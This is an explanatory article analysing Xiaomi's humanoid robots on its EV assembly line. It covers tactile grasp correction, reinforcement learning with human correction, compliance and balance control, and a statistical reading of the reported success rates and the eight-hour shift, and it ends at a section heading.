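Xiaomi-Robotics-0 works from camera images, but the robot's fingers block the camera's view of a nut as they close around it, when precision matters most. *TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four Xiaomi researchers, reports that thin edges also give a camera little information and that depth cameras give blurred readings near thin or shiny objects.

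Touch readings can also be misleading, because a finger that brushes against the fixture registers pressure unrelated to the nut. Robotics and Automation News reported in March that Xiaomi gave this as its reason for combining cameras with touch sensors and the position sensors in the robot's joints.

### Correcting the grip by touch

TacRefineNet is a neural network that corrects a slightly wrong grasp by touch alone. It runs on a five-fingered hand. Each fingertip has 99 pressure sensors in an 11-by-9 grid, spaced about 1.1 millimeters apart. Each sensor gives a number from 0 to 255, like the brightness of a pixel, so the software can treat the pressure on a fingertip as a small picture.

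An engineer first places the hand on an object in the desired grasp and records the pressure pictures and the positions of the finger joints. When the hand later grasps the object slightly wrong, the network compares the new pictures with the recorded ones and predicts how the wrist should move. The hand opens, the wrist moves, and the hand closes again. In the experiments, the hand could repeat this up to five times. As a formula,

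Δx = π(I, I\*, q, q\*)

where I and I\* are the current and target pressure pictures, q and q\* are the current and target joint positions, π is the network, and Δx is the change in the wrist's position and angle.

A person would roll the object between their fingers instead. This hand has only six driven joints and can't do much of that, so the wrist makes the correction. Something else has to hold the object while the hand is open, and Wang and colleagues fixed their objects rigidly in place. A nut sitting in a feeder might stay put, but one the robot has already lifted would fall. At the nut-loading station, the method therefore probably suits picking up a nut better than fitting it to the pin.

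The engineers trained the network entirely in simulation, on 156,007 grasps of 15 objects: five thin plates, five discs and five rods. They paired grasps at random, with one as the current grasp and the other as the target. For each pair, the correct output is the target wrist position minus the current one. If the wrist was at 3 millimeters in the current grasp and at −2 in the target, it should move by −5. Ten thousand grasps of one object give 100 million such pairs. An engineer can later choose any target within the sampled range without retraining the network.

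Touch shows only the errors that change the pressure on the fingertips. If the hand slides along a smooth rod, the pictures stay the same, so the engineers didn't have the network correct that error. A splined nut could pose the same problem if its outside is round, because the robot has to turn it to the right angle and turning it would barely change the pressure. A six-sided nut has corners that the sensors can detect.

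An attempt counted as a success if the wrist ended up within 10 millimeters and 10 degrees of the target. The target was either fixed at the demonstrated grasp or picked at random from the sampled range.

| Objects and target | Simulation, within 10 mm and 10° | Real hand, within 10 mm and 10° | Real hand, within 5 mm and 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects, fixed target | 99.5% | 80.7% | 26.0% |
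| Training objects, random target | 85.9% | 59.3% | 22.0% |
| New objects, fixed target | 86.9% | 36.7% | 11.7% |
| New objects, random target | 44.2% | 13.3% | 5.0% |

The real hand made ten attempts per object for each kind of target. On the training objects, its average error after five corrections was about 5.2 millimeters and 3.5 degrees. The sharp drop on new objects matters for the factory because the training set contained no nuts, so Xiaomi would probably have had to add them to the simulation.

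An error of 5 millimeters is far too large for fitting a nut onto a ridged pin. ChinaEVHome names TacRefineNet as part of the system used in the March trial, but the published version could not have achieved the trial's 90% success rate on its own. Either the factory version is much more accurate, or it only improves the grasp and the rest of the system handles the final fit.

The number of fingers also matters. In simulation, the network did almost as well with three fingertips as with five (82.4% against 83.7%), but with two it reached only 67.4%. A small nut may leave room for only two or three.

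### Practicing with a human supervisor

Xiaomi's March post on the factory trial linked to a paper about a second method, in which a robot practices while a person corrects it. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on bolts. The robot had to stand a bolt upright, pick it up, and fit it onto a stud in a slot partly hidden from the cameras.

This laboratory setup had one seven-jointed arm, a gripper and two cameras, but no touch sensors. The arm ran on Octo, an open vision-language-action model with 0.27 billion parameters, far smaller than Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

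A robot that only copies people depends on the quality and variety of their demonstrations. With reinforcement learning, it also tries its own movements, and training makes the successful ones more likely. But the robot gets a reward only at the end of each attempt, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which doesn't show which movements helped.

A second network, called the critic, estimates how much each movement helps. Its score Q(s, a) is the reward the robot can expect if it makes movement a in situation s. The engineers train the critic to satisfy

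Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and movement, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, for example, a movement ten steps before a certain success scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A movement that is sure to jam the bolt for good scores 0.

The network that chooses the movements, called the actor, then trains on a loss with two parts:

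L = λ₁‖a − a\*‖² − λ₂Q(s, a)

The first part penalizes differences from the demonstrated movement a\*, and the second favors movements the critic scores highly. The engineers began with 20 demonstrations of each task and weights of λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, so the actor mostly copied the demonstrations. Once the robot started practicing, they set both weights to 0.5.

Suppose the demonstrated movement scores 0.5, and a slightly different movement, with a squared difference of 0.1, scores 0.9. With the first pair of weights, the loss is −0.05 for copying the demonstration and 0.01 for the new movement, so training favors copying. With the second pair, the losses are −0.25 and −0.40, so training favors the new movement.

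During practice, a supervisor watches the arm and, when it does something unsafe or unhelpful, takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions. The software also labels these corrections in words. It adds up the movement over five steps, which take half a second, and if the arm has moved more than a millimeter to the right, the label is "move right". Jin and colleagues call this "talk-and-tweak".

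The labeled corrections train a third network, the refinement actor. Like Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the main actor turns random noise into movements, but it takes one step instead of five. The noise is normally centered on zero, and different noise can produce different movements. When a person gives a command, the refinement actor shifts this center, which leaves the main actor's parameters unchanged but makes it more likely to move as asked.

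After 101 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded in all 25 test attempts at each of the three tasks. Without the refinement actor, its success rate averaged 86.7% after 128 minutes. A method that only imitated the supervisor's corrections averaged 25.3% with a similar amount of data, which suggests that reinforcement learning made a large difference. But another method that combined reinforcement learning with human correction had a success rate of zero. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the way it handled several tasks at once.

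An operator could still give the arm commands during the tests that produced the 100% result. The version without a refinement actor couldn't take such commands, so its 86.7% is probably a better guide to what the arm could do alone. The arm also attempted each task only 25 times, and an arm with a true success rate of 90% would succeed 25 times in a row about 7% of the time.

The arm completed all three steps for a single bolt in nine runs out of ten, but handled four bolts in a row, or 12 steps, in only five out of ten. The four-bolt result is consistent with a success rate of about 94% per step, since 0.94 multiplied by itself 12 times is just under a half.

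Practice on one arm also failed to carry over to another. A model that reached 100% on the first arm scored zero on a second, mainly because the engineers had installed the arms differently and the backgrounds in the camera images differed. When the model practiced on both arms at once, using data from both, it reached nearly 100% in 47 minutes. This could matter at the nut-loading station, where two robots work side by side and each has its own view of the fixture.

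### Reinforcement learning in the factory

Xiaomi has described its factory training only in outline. According to Xiaomi Tech, the training combines the vision-language-action model with reinforcement learning, which reduces the need for recordings of people operating robots remotely. The software uses vision, touch and joint positions to judge how the job is going, partly to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

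The reward has to be accurate. If the software classifies a crooked nut as properly seated, it rewards the movements that made it crooked, and the robot learns to repeat them. A camera might miss a small gap under the nut, and a touch sensor might register a jammed nut as one that has reached the bottom of the pin. Both sensors are less likely to be wrong at the same time than either one is alone.

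It is less clear whether people corrected the factory robots as they practiced. Xiaomi's post links to the bolt paper as earlier technical work but doesn't say that the robots at the station learned by talk-and-tweak. The paper shows that Xiaomi's engineers had a working method for a similar job, but its numbers don't describe the factory.

### Yielding when a cover jams

Xiaomi describes another method for the console side covers, called compliance, in which the arm yields to resistance instead of forcing its way along the planned path. 中华网 reports that the robot senses force at the end of its arm, and that Xiaomi's engineers used this to develop an "active compliance" strategy for when a cover snags on the rack.

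Xiaomi hasn't published the equations, but engineers commonly make an arm behave like a spring:

F = K(x₀ − x)

Here x₀ is the hand's target position, x is its actual position, K is the arm's stiffness, and F is the force the arm applies. If the rack stops the hand 5 millimeters short of its target, an arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter pushes with 50 newtons, about the weight of five liters of water. At 500 newtons per meter, it pushes with only 2.5 newtons. The softer arm is less likely to crumple the cover, but it places the cover less precisely because friction or the cover's weight can push it off course.

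Yielding prevents damage, and the "active" part of the strategy is to shift and try again until the cover fits into the slot. According to 辛, the robot bases each adjustment on the resistance it senses instead of repeating a programmed movement. If a corner of the cover catches on the edge of the slot, for example, a small sideways shift or tilt may free it. QbitAI reported that during the eight-hour run in November, the arms pulled out jammed covers and reinserted them without help from the safety staff standing by.

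The robot can also prevent some jams by changing its grip with both hands before the cover reaches the rack. It finishes with finer adjustments based on the positions of its finger joints. This is closer to what a person does than TacRefineNet's method of opening the hand and grasping again, and the second hand can support the cover in the meantime.

### Keeping the whole body steady

A humanoid's arm is attached to a body that moves. If the robot sways a tenth of a degree at the ankles, a hand one meter above the floor moves almost 2 millimeters. That could be enough to make a nut miss its pin, even if the arm moves perfectly.

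Xiaomi uses two kinds of controller to deal with this. One is the controller that ranks balance above the robot's other goals. It computes joint movements using quadratic programming, a standard way of minimizing squared errors within fixed limits, and enforces the ranking with null-space projection. Similarly, a person with a palm pressed flat against a wall can swing the elbow up and down without moving the hand, so the elbow is free to serve another purpose, such as avoiding a shelf.

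Engineers trained the other controller by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it learned from random disturbances and failures how to keep the robot balanced. Xiaomi put the number of disturbances in the hundreds of millions, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*, while Xiaomi Tech's summary puts it in the billions. The difference may come from translation, since Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of 100 million. After simulation, the controller ran on the real robot without further training.

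The ranked controller can guarantee that a reach stays within safe limits as long as its model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate. The trained controller is better suited to events that are hard to model but that it has encountered in training, such as a cart bumping the robot or a stuck cover suddenly coming free. Xiaomi hasn't published factory test results for either controller, such as how far the hands sway or how often a robot loses its balance.

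### What raised success from 90.2% to 98%?

Xiaomi attributes the improvement to four months of iteration, according to TechNode, but that doesn't explain what changed. Judging by 凤凰网's account, Lei Jun didn't explain the rise in his July post either.

钟, writing for the technology site IT168, credited combined improvements in perception, control and decision-making, along with data gathered on the line, with helping the robots locate parts more accurately and adjust their grip better. This explanation is plausible, but 钟 doesn't attribute it to Xiaomi or say how much each improvement contributed.

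The robots already used reinforcement learning and combined vision with touch in March, when they succeeded 90.2% of the time. Clubic linked the later 98% rate to these methods. Having them can't explain the rise, but Xiaomi may have got better at using them. For instance, more practice at the station would have given the model more examples of jammed and crooked nuts to learn from.

Additional practice is probably the main cause of the improvement. The robots were doing one fixed job with one kind of nut, and such jobs tend to fail in a few ways that engineers can fix one by one. Xiaomi had already identified several by March, including poorly aligned ridges and the pull of the magnetic pin. The bolt experiments also show that a robot can improve quickly when it practices a narrow task. Compliance is a less likely cause, since Xiaomi described the new strategy for covers, not nuts.

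Some of the improvement may have come from something other than learning. Xiaomi may have switched to its newer robot, which has better hands, between the two measurements. Because Xiaomi owns the factory, its engineers could also have changed the feeder to present each nut at the same angle, or weakened the magnet in the pin. Changes like these are routine in factories and can prevent more failures than months of training.

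No published test separates these causes. Xiaomi could measure touch's contribution, for example, by running the July system with and without it on the same robot at the same station. If removing touch lowered the success rate from 98% to 96%, Xiaomi would need about 1,100 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At the line's fastest pace, that would take about 24 hours per version.

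## What does a 98% success rate mean on a production line?

Failures fell from 9.8% of attempts in March to 2% in July, almost a fivefold drop. Parolari points out that even two errors per hundred attempts matter on a line that can make thousands of cars.

The robots' success rate rose 7.8 percentage points in four months and is one point below the human pass rate of 99%. To close that gap, they would have to halve their failures again, from 2% to 1%.

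### A failure every hour

If the robots make one attempt per cycle and the line runs at its fastest pace of 76 seconds per cycle, an eight-hour shift has 379 cycles. At a 98% success rate, one attempt in 50 fails on average, or about one every 63 minutes.

| | Robots in March (90.2%) | Robots in July (98%) | Workers (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 attempts | 9.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Average time between failures | 13 minutes | 63 minutes | 127 minutes |
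| Failures in an eight-hour shift | 37 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Chance of three hours without a failure | Less than 1 in 2 million | 6% | 24% |

The last row is the success rate raised to the power of 142, the number of cycles in three hours. For the July robots, 0.98¹⁴² is about 0.06, so repeating the March trial with them would probably still produce failures, most likely about three.

The number of failures in a single shift can differ a lot from these averages. Robots with a true success rate of 98% would have between 3 and 13 failures in most shifts, and workers at 99% would have between 1 and 8. In about one shift in ten, the robots would have fewer failures than the workers by chance.

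The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In a factory, failures often come in bursts, for example because a robot's fingertip has worn down or a batch of nuts is slightly out of shape. If the robots' failures always came four at a time, the average would still be 7.6 per shift, but the chance of three hours without a failure would rise from 6% to about 49%. A long run without failures is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the robots may not have been given a bad batch yet.

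The 63 minutes in the table is different from the robots' mean time between failures. According to Zhang and Xing, Lei Jun named that measure and the success rate in March as key measures that were improving. Engineers normally use "mean time between failures" for breakdowns of the machine itself, such as a seized joint or a fall, so a robot can miss a pin every hour and still go weeks without a breakdown.

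### Both nuts have to be right

In March, Xiaomi reported a success rate for "simultaneous dual-side installation" (ChinaEVHome's translation). By that definition, a cycle succeeds only if the robots get both sides right, so the success rate for each side must be higher than the overall rate.

If *s* is the success rate on one side, and errors on the two sides are independent, then

s² = 0.98, so s ≈ 0.99

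The same calculation gives 95% per side for March. Each side's failure rate would then have fallen from about 5% to about 1%.

The result doesn't depend much on whether the two sides fail independently. Their average success rate has to be between 98%, if a problem such as bad lighting always makes both fail together, and 99%, if they never fail in the same cycle.

These figures are per side, and a side may take more than one nut. Parolari describes the robots placing nuts at two positioning points, which suggests one nut per side. If each side took two nuts, a 98% success rate for the whole cycle would mean about 99.5% per nut.

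The wording in July was slightly different. 凤凰网 and 辛 both give a success rate for 双侧作业, or "work on both sides", without the word "simultaneous". Xiaomi presented the 98% as a rise from 90.2%, so it probably measured the same thing both times. If the 98% were an average over the two sides, counted separately, both sides would succeed in only 96% of cycles. The station would then have a failure every 32 minutes, or 15 in a shift.

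TechNode's English report leaves out "both sides", so a reader would naturally take its 98% as the success rate for a single nut. That makes the robots look worse than they probably are.

### How many attempts were there?

The number of attempts limits how precise a success rate can be. The March trial may have had 143 attempts, one for each cycle that could start in its three hours. With 129 successes, that gives 90.2%, but this could easily be a coincidence because many other pairs of numbers give the same rate.

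For July, even the duration is unknown. If the robots did another three-hour run and succeeded in 139 of 142 cycles, their success rate would round to 98%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit such a result, would run from about 94% to 99.3%. At the low end, the robots would fail every 21 minutes on average, and at the high end, every three hours.

Even runs this short would be enough to show that the robots had improved. The March run would have had 14 failures and the July run 3. If nothing had changed, a gap that wide would appear in only about one in a hundred such comparisons.

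Comparing the robots with people takes far more data, because 98% and 99% are close. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, Xiaomi would need about 2,300 attempts each from robots and workers. At the line's fastest pace, each group would need about 49 hours, or six full shifts. If Xiaomi already knew the human rate precisely from its production records, about 1,000 robot attempts would be enough.

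Xiaomi may well have that much data. Its team tested the robots in the factory every week, and 1,000 attempts take only 21 hours. But the company would also have to say which attempts the 98% figure includes. Suppose the robots' true success rate were 96% and the team made ten three-hour runs. The best of the ten would reach 98% or more about 86% of the time. There is no sign that Xiaomi picked its best run, but the percentage alone can't rule that out.

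Rounding adds some uncertainty, because Xiaomi gave the March figure to one decimal place but the July figure as a whole number. A rate that rounds to 98% could be anywhere from 97.5% (a failure every 51 minutes) to 98.5% (a failure every 84 minutes).

### What counts as a success?

Xiaomi did not disclose the number of attempts, what it counted as an error, or whether it included attempts that needed rework or human help, as All About Industries noted in July. In *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock*, eWEEK had asked for similar details about the company's earlier factory update, including how the robot behaves when a part is misaligned.

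Retries can change a success rate a great deal. Manufacturers distinguish between first-pass yield, the share of units that are right without any rework, and final yield, the share that are right in the end. If a robot succeeds on its first try with probability *p*, and rescues a share *r* of its failed first tries, its final success rate is

S = p + (1 − p)r

A robot that seats the nut on the first try 90% of the time and corrects 80% of its failures has a 98% success rate (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). So does a robot that seats it on the first try 98% of the time and never corrects a failure.

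Xiaomi's figure is probably closer to a final yield, because in March the company evidently counted nuts that needed a correction or two as successes. A small adjustment while the nut is touching the pin is arguably part of the same attempt, but fetching another nut is clearly a new attempt.

A nut that goes on at the second try is as good as any other if the robot finishes in time, but each retry uses up part of the cycle. If a normal placement took 40 seconds and each retry took 30, the robot could fit only one retry into the 76-second cycle. On a line running at 110 seconds per car, it could fit in two.

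The success rate therefore depends on the pace, which is why the missing cycle time for July matters. If the robot in this example corrected 80% of its failures with each retry, its success rate would be 98% at 76 seconds and 99.6% at 110 seconds, with no improvement in skill.

Real retries would help less than this, because the second try often fails for the same reason as the first. A nut with a damaged spline won't fit however many times the robot turns it. A robot that can recognize such a problem and fetch another nut will recover from more failures than one that keeps trying the same nut.

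The March reports gave the success rate and the cycle time as separate results. They don't show whether a nut that was fitted correctly but took 80 seconds counted as a success. They also don't show whether 76 seconds was a limit on every cycle or an average. If it was an average, some cycles could have taken longer, and each of those could hold up the line.

Human help could also inflate the figure. If staff rescued four attempts in a shift by remote control and Xiaomi counted them as successes, the robots' unaided success rate would be about 97%, with a failure every 42 minutes.

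### Is the human 99% comparable?

Xiaomi uses the term 成功率 (success rate) for the robots and 合格率 (pass rate) for the workers. TechNode translates 合格率 as "qualification rate", which sounds like a measure of the workers' training.

A success rate measures what happens during an attempt, while a pass rate normally measures the state of the work afterwards. A worker who drops a nut picks up another, and a worker who feels a nut go on crooked takes it off and refits it. Neither slip affects the pass rate, because the nut is in place at inspection.

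To compare robots and workers fairly, Xiaomi would have to inspect the fixture at the end of each cycle, using the same standard and time limit for both. Counting a robot's dropped nut as a failure but ignoring a worker's would be unfair to the robots. Xiaomi would also have to record separately any help the robots received, because counting nuts that needed staff to step in by remote control as robot successes would overstate the robots' performance.

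It also matters whether the human figure is for one side or both. If workers get 99% of individual placements right, the robots have probably already caught up, since 98% for both sides is about 99% for each. If workers get both sides right 99% of the time, the robots still fail twice as often, at 2% compared with 1%.

Neither 凤凰网 nor 辛 explains how Xiaomi arrived at the human rate. The rate could be a measurement, a long-run average from quality records or a target the factory sets for its staff. Parolari describes it as a standard that Xiaomi attributes to experienced workers. New workers would presumably do worse, at least at first.

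The 99% figure can't be the share of cars that leave the factory without a fault from this station. Xiaomi delivers about 100,000 cars a quarter. If every car needed these nuts and 1% of operations failed and were never corrected, about a thousand cars a quarter would have a missing or badly fitted nut in the floor. The factory must catch nearly all of these errors later, whether a robot or a person makes them.

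### What a failure costs

A failure does little harm if someone catches it before the nut is tightened, because a worker or the robot can remove the bad nut and put on another. If each failure stopped the station for a minute, the robots' 7.6 failures per shift would reduce the line's output by about six cars out of 379. If a worker standing nearby could correct the nut within the same cycle, the line would lose no cars, though the factory would still be paying for the worker.

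A failure that nobody catches can cost a whole floor casting. The share of failures that the factory catches can therefore matter more than the success rate. If *S* is the success rate and *d* is the share of failures caught, the share of bad nuts that get through is

(1 − S)(1 − d)

If robots succeed 98% of the time and sensors catch 99% of their failures, 2 bad operations in every 10,000 reach the tightening equipment. Workers who succeed 99% of the time but notice only 90% of their mistakes let through 10 in every 10,000. In this example, the robots fail twice as often as the workers but let through a fifth as many bad operations.

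The robots' cameras and touch sensors could do part of this checking. Automatic tightening tools also commonly measure how much force it takes to turn a nut and how far it turns, which can reveal that the nut started crooked. But by then it may already have begun to cut into the casting.

A check can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly rejected 1% of good placements, it would add nearly four interruptions per shift to the 7.6 real failures. Engineers can make the check less strict, but it will then miss more misplaced nuts. The right balance depends on how much a damaged casting costs compared with a short stop.

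Failures also add up along the line. If ten stations each succeeded 98% of the time, only 82% of cars would pass all ten without a failure. That share would rise to 90% if each station succeeded 99% of the time, and to 99% at 99.9%. A factory can tolerate one station that fails once an hour, especially with a worker close by, but ten such stations would average one failure every six minutes.

The two newer jobs, at 90%, fail five times as often as nut loading, but their failures are probably less disruptive. A cover that won't go into its slot can wait until someone straightens it, and an unfolded bin mainly takes up space. A cover in the wrong slot is more serious because the assembly line could receive a panel of the wrong color, although the worker who fits it would probably notice. The success rates alone aren't enough to determine which of the three jobs causes the factory the most trouble.

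### Ten thousand in a row

Lei Jun's standard from March, ten thousand successes in a row, is much higher than either the robots' success rate or the workers'. At one attempt per cycle, 10,000 attempts take about 211 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Robots with a 98% success rate would fail about 200 of them. Their chance of never failing is effectively zero (0.98¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁸⁸).

If Lei's standard applied to each attempt at this station, workers wouldn't meet it either. With a 99% success rate, they would fail about 100 times in 10,000 operations, and their chance of a perfect run would also be practically zero.

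A robot would need a success rate of about 99.993%, or one failure in every 14,400 attempts, to have even a 50% chance of 10,000 successes in a row. That means cutting the July failure rate by a factor of almost 300. If failures kept falling fivefold every four months, that would take a little over 14 months. Progress will probably be slower, because engineers tend to fix the common failures first, leaving many rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts appears only about once a month on a single-shift line, so collecting enough examples to learn from takes a long time.

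Lei's standard makes more sense when applied to the whole station, including its sensors and the people who correct mistakes. If the robots succeed 98% of the time, the station would have to catch and correct about 99.65% of their failures to have an even chance of sending out 10,000 good floors in a row. If workers with a 99% success rate did the job instead, the station would have to catch and correct about 99.3% of their failures.

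Xiaomi's working target seems to be about 99%, much lower than Lei's, since You Yangwei estimated that the robots were one percentage point short of it. Robots that met that target would still fail about every two hours. In March, Xiaomi named yield and cycle time as bottlenecks for wider use, according to Humanoid Guide.

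## Can the robots work a full shift?

On 3 November 2026 Xiaomi announced that two of its humanoid robots had sorted console side covers for eight hours, their first attempt at a full shift. The company published no success rate, part count or pace for the run, so it is better evidence of endurance than of accuracy.

| | March | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Nut loading | Cover sorting | Cover sorting |
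| Length | 3 hours | 15 minutes of uncut video | 8 hours |
| Success rate | 90.2% | 90% for the job as a whole | Not published |
| Pace | 76 seconds per cycle | Not published | Enough for the station's needs that day |

The robots reached a 98% success rate at the nut-loading station, where their longest published run is still three hours. At that rate and the line's fastest pace, they would have about a 1 in 2,100 chance of working eight hours without a failure. Mistakes matter less in cover sorting, where the timing is probably looser.

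### The 15-minute video

辛 presented the uncut July video as a sign of lasting stability. The lack of cuts rules out the common trick of splicing together successful attempts, but Xiaomi could still choose which 15 minutes to publish.

A robot that sorts one cover a minute and succeeds 90% of the time has a 21% chance of working for 15 minutes without a failure. If the team filmed such a robot for three hours and split the footage into twelve 15-minute clips, there would be a 94% chance that at least one clip showed no failures. Fifteen minutes is also too short to drain a battery or wear down a fingertip.

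### Eight hours in November

Xiaomi announced the longer run on the opening day of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where it also received two awards. One was for the robotics division's technology, but Gasgoo reports that the judges gave it for a general-purpose robot model, not the factory work.

Lei Jun called the run eight hours of "stable" work, according to 中财网's *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业 机器人应用加速落地* (2026). In its technical account, relayed by IT之家, Xiaomi said more cautiously that the robots had "initially" shown that they could work at the level of a production line.

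QbitAI, which gives the fullest description, reports that the two robots worked side by side in the final assembly workshop and stopped only to charge. When a robot missed its grip or a cover jammed in the rack, the robot adjusted its wrist angle, pulled the cover partway out, realigned it and pushed it back in.

If a cover fell, a wheeled robot left its own work to clear it away. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) describes this robot as a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. So the run depended on at least three robots, not two. Wheels suit this job because a legged robot has to keep its balance while crouching to reach the floor.

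The robots in November were probably newer than those in the March trial. Gasgoo refers to Xiaomi's latest robot, and 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人最新进展公布* (2026) also says the new generation did the run. The increase from three hours to eight may therefore be partly due to better hardware, as well as to the station's easier timing.

The robots probably used hands to hold the covers, though this is less clear. QbitAI mentions suction cups, but no other account of the run supports this, and the same article says that Xiaomi unveiled a hand with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) in October.

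### Did anyone help?

A safety worker stood by throughout and never had to step in, according to QbitAI. Xiaomi sped up its footage of the eight-hour shift by 10 to 100 times, so it is weaker evidence than the uncut video from July.

A short intervention would be easy to miss in video sped up 100 times. ITBear described a remote repair of a bent bin latch that took eight seconds. At that speed, it would last less than a tenth of a second, or two or three frames.

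A viewer might not notice remote help even at normal speed, because the robot would keep moving. In July, Xiaomi had a system for taking over the robots remotely, and the accounts of the November run don't mention whether anyone used it. The safety worker was idle, which shows only that nobody at the station had to help.

Even if nobody helped remotely either, one shift is a small sample. A station that needed help every 2.7 hours on average would still get through an eight-hour shift without help about 5% of the time.

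### Charging in turn

QbitAI reports that a robot walked to a charging post when its battery ran low, and its partner carried on alone. Maxam writes that Xiaomi didn't explain how the robots kept going, but cites a post on the Japanese blogging platform note that reports charging at 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes into the shift.

If those times are right, a charge lasts about three hours. The March run also lasted three hours, so it may have ended when the batteries ran low.

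Two robots that start with full batteries and do the same work will run low at about the same time, so to take turns charging, one has to leave before its battery is low. If charging takes half an hour, for example, the first robot could leave after two and a half hours and return just as the second runs out.

The station also has only one robot working while the other is away. If each robot charged twice for half an hour, the pair would lose two of their 16 working hours, or about 12%. To keep up, they would have to sort faster than required the rest of the time or build up a reserve of covers.

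### Orders from the factory's software

The robots received work orders from the factory's manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that tracks each car through production and sends each station its next task. QbitAI reports that the program assigning work to the two robots connects directly to the MES and to the network that runs the automatic carts.

Suppose the next four cars need covers of types A, B, A and C. The MES sends this list with a slot number for each cover, and a cart takes the batch away once all four slots are full.

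A shared list also helps one robot take over from another. If a robot leaves to charge after filling slots 1 and 2, its partner can see that slots 3 and 4 are still empty. The list could also help if a robot drops the B cover, since the robots then need another B for slot 2 and the cart must wait until they have placed it.

The cart leaves without anyone's approval, so nobody has to look at the rack, and the robots' judgment of their own work becomes more important. If a robot wrongly registers a slot as full, the cart can leave with a gap, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a worker on the assembly line reaches for the missing cover.

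QbitAI argues that Xiaomi can connect its robots this closely because it owns the factory, whereas other car makers are reluctant to share their production data with an outside robotics company. That is plausible, though a robot needs only a small part of this data. A list of covers and slots would be enough for this job.

### How many covers did they sort?

Maxam cites the electric-vehicle site Electrek, which noted that Xiaomi gave neither the number of covers nor a success rate. The only published measure of output is that the robots met the station's needs for the whole day. Without knowing those needs, we can only estimate how much the robots had to do.

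At its fastest pace, the line produces 379 cars in eight hours. If each car needs a left and a right cover, the robots had to sort 758 covers, or one every 76 seconds for each robot, not counting time spent charging. If each car needs only one sorted cover, each robot had 152 seconds per cover.

The true number could be higher, or lower if the line was running slowly. Xiaomi delivered about 1,145 cars a day between April and June, three times what one line can produce in eight hours at that pace, so the factory must run for longer or have more than one line. QbitAI describes the run as a whole shift, and Xiaomi as the station's whole day. These descriptions match only if the station works one shift a day or sorts covers in advance for the other shifts.

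At July's 90% success rate, the robots would fail on about 76 of the estimated 758 covers, or one failure every six minutes. If the safety worker had nothing to do, the robots must have recovered from nearly all of these failures or become much more reliable since July.

If the 90% counted only first tries, ordinary retries could explain how the robots worked a shift without help. If it already included retries, as Xiaomi's figure for nuts probably did, the robots must have improved a great deal, unless the wheeled robot did a lot of the work.

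The robots could also have finished the shift with some covers in the wrong slots, because a misplaced cover wouldn't stop them. Xiaomi hasn't published an inspection of the finished racks.

### Mean time between failures

The run provides some evidence on breakdowns. Lei Jun said in March that mean time between failures was improving, but gave no figure. TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) also includes the remark.

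Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the total working time divided by the number of breakdowns:

MTBF = working time / breakdowns

If ten robots each work 100 hours and break down four times in total, their mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1,000 / 4 = 250 hours. A jammed cover that the robot frees on its own wouldn't normally count as a breakdown.

A high success rate doesn't guarantee a long mean time between failures (MTBF), because a robot might place every cover perfectly and still overheat after an hour. Engineers also improve the two differently, for example with more training data for accuracy and better cooling for endurance.

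A robot may become less accurate over a shift as its motors warm up, its fingertips wear and the light in the workshop changes. An average success rate wouldn't show this decline, because 90% over three hours could mean 90% in every hour, or 95% in the first, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. TechRepublic wrote of the March trial that a factory needs a machine to work as well in its third hour as in its first minute.

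eWEEK had asked whether the robots' performance would hold up despite wear, changes in lighting and small differences between parts. Eight hours of work tests all three to some extent. Hourly success rates would show how well the robots coped, but Xiaomi hasn't published any.

The two robots worked for a combined 16 hours, less the time they spent charging, and none of the accounts mentions a breakdown. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in a working time *t* is

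P = e^(−t/MTBF)

If the robots' mean time between failures were 100 hours, two robots would have an 85% chance of getting through the shift without a breakdown. At 16 hours, the chance would be 37%, and at 5.3 hours, 5%. The run is good evidence that the robots don't break down every few hours, but it can't show whether they typically go two shifts or two months between breakdowns.

If a factory could accept one breakdown a month from the pair, and they worked 22 shifts a month, each robot would need a mean time between failures of about 350 hours. To show that with 95% confidence, the pair would have to complete about 66 shifts, or three months of work, without a breakdown.

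How long a repair takes matters as well. Engineers combine the two in a measure called availability, the share of the time a machine is ready to work:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + average repair time)

A robot that breaks down every 16 hours but needs only a ten-minute restart is available 99% of the time. If each breakdown takes a technician four hours to fix, availability falls to 80%. Xiaomi has published neither repair times nor uptime.

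Having two robots at the station helps with breakdowns as well as charging. If each robot is available 80% of the time and they break down independently, at least one is working 96% of the time. But a single robot may not keep up for long, and a fault in the software they share could stop both at once.

Zhou Ershuang, an analyst at Soochow Securities quoted by 中财网, expects data from real work to improve the models that control robots and thinks the industry is nearing a turning point. One shift provides little such data, and Maxam's report of 21 November still mentions only one.

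## How easily can the robots learn new jobs?

Xiaomi's robots worked at one station in March and three by July, but Xiaomi hasn't published how much data or engineering time each new station took. The best public evidence of how fast its software learns comes from outside the factory. In tests of a newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, robots learned four new tasks, such as loading a washing machine, from about nine hours of demonstrations each. They succeeded 75% of the time, which is impressive for so little data but far too low for a production line.

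### From one station to three

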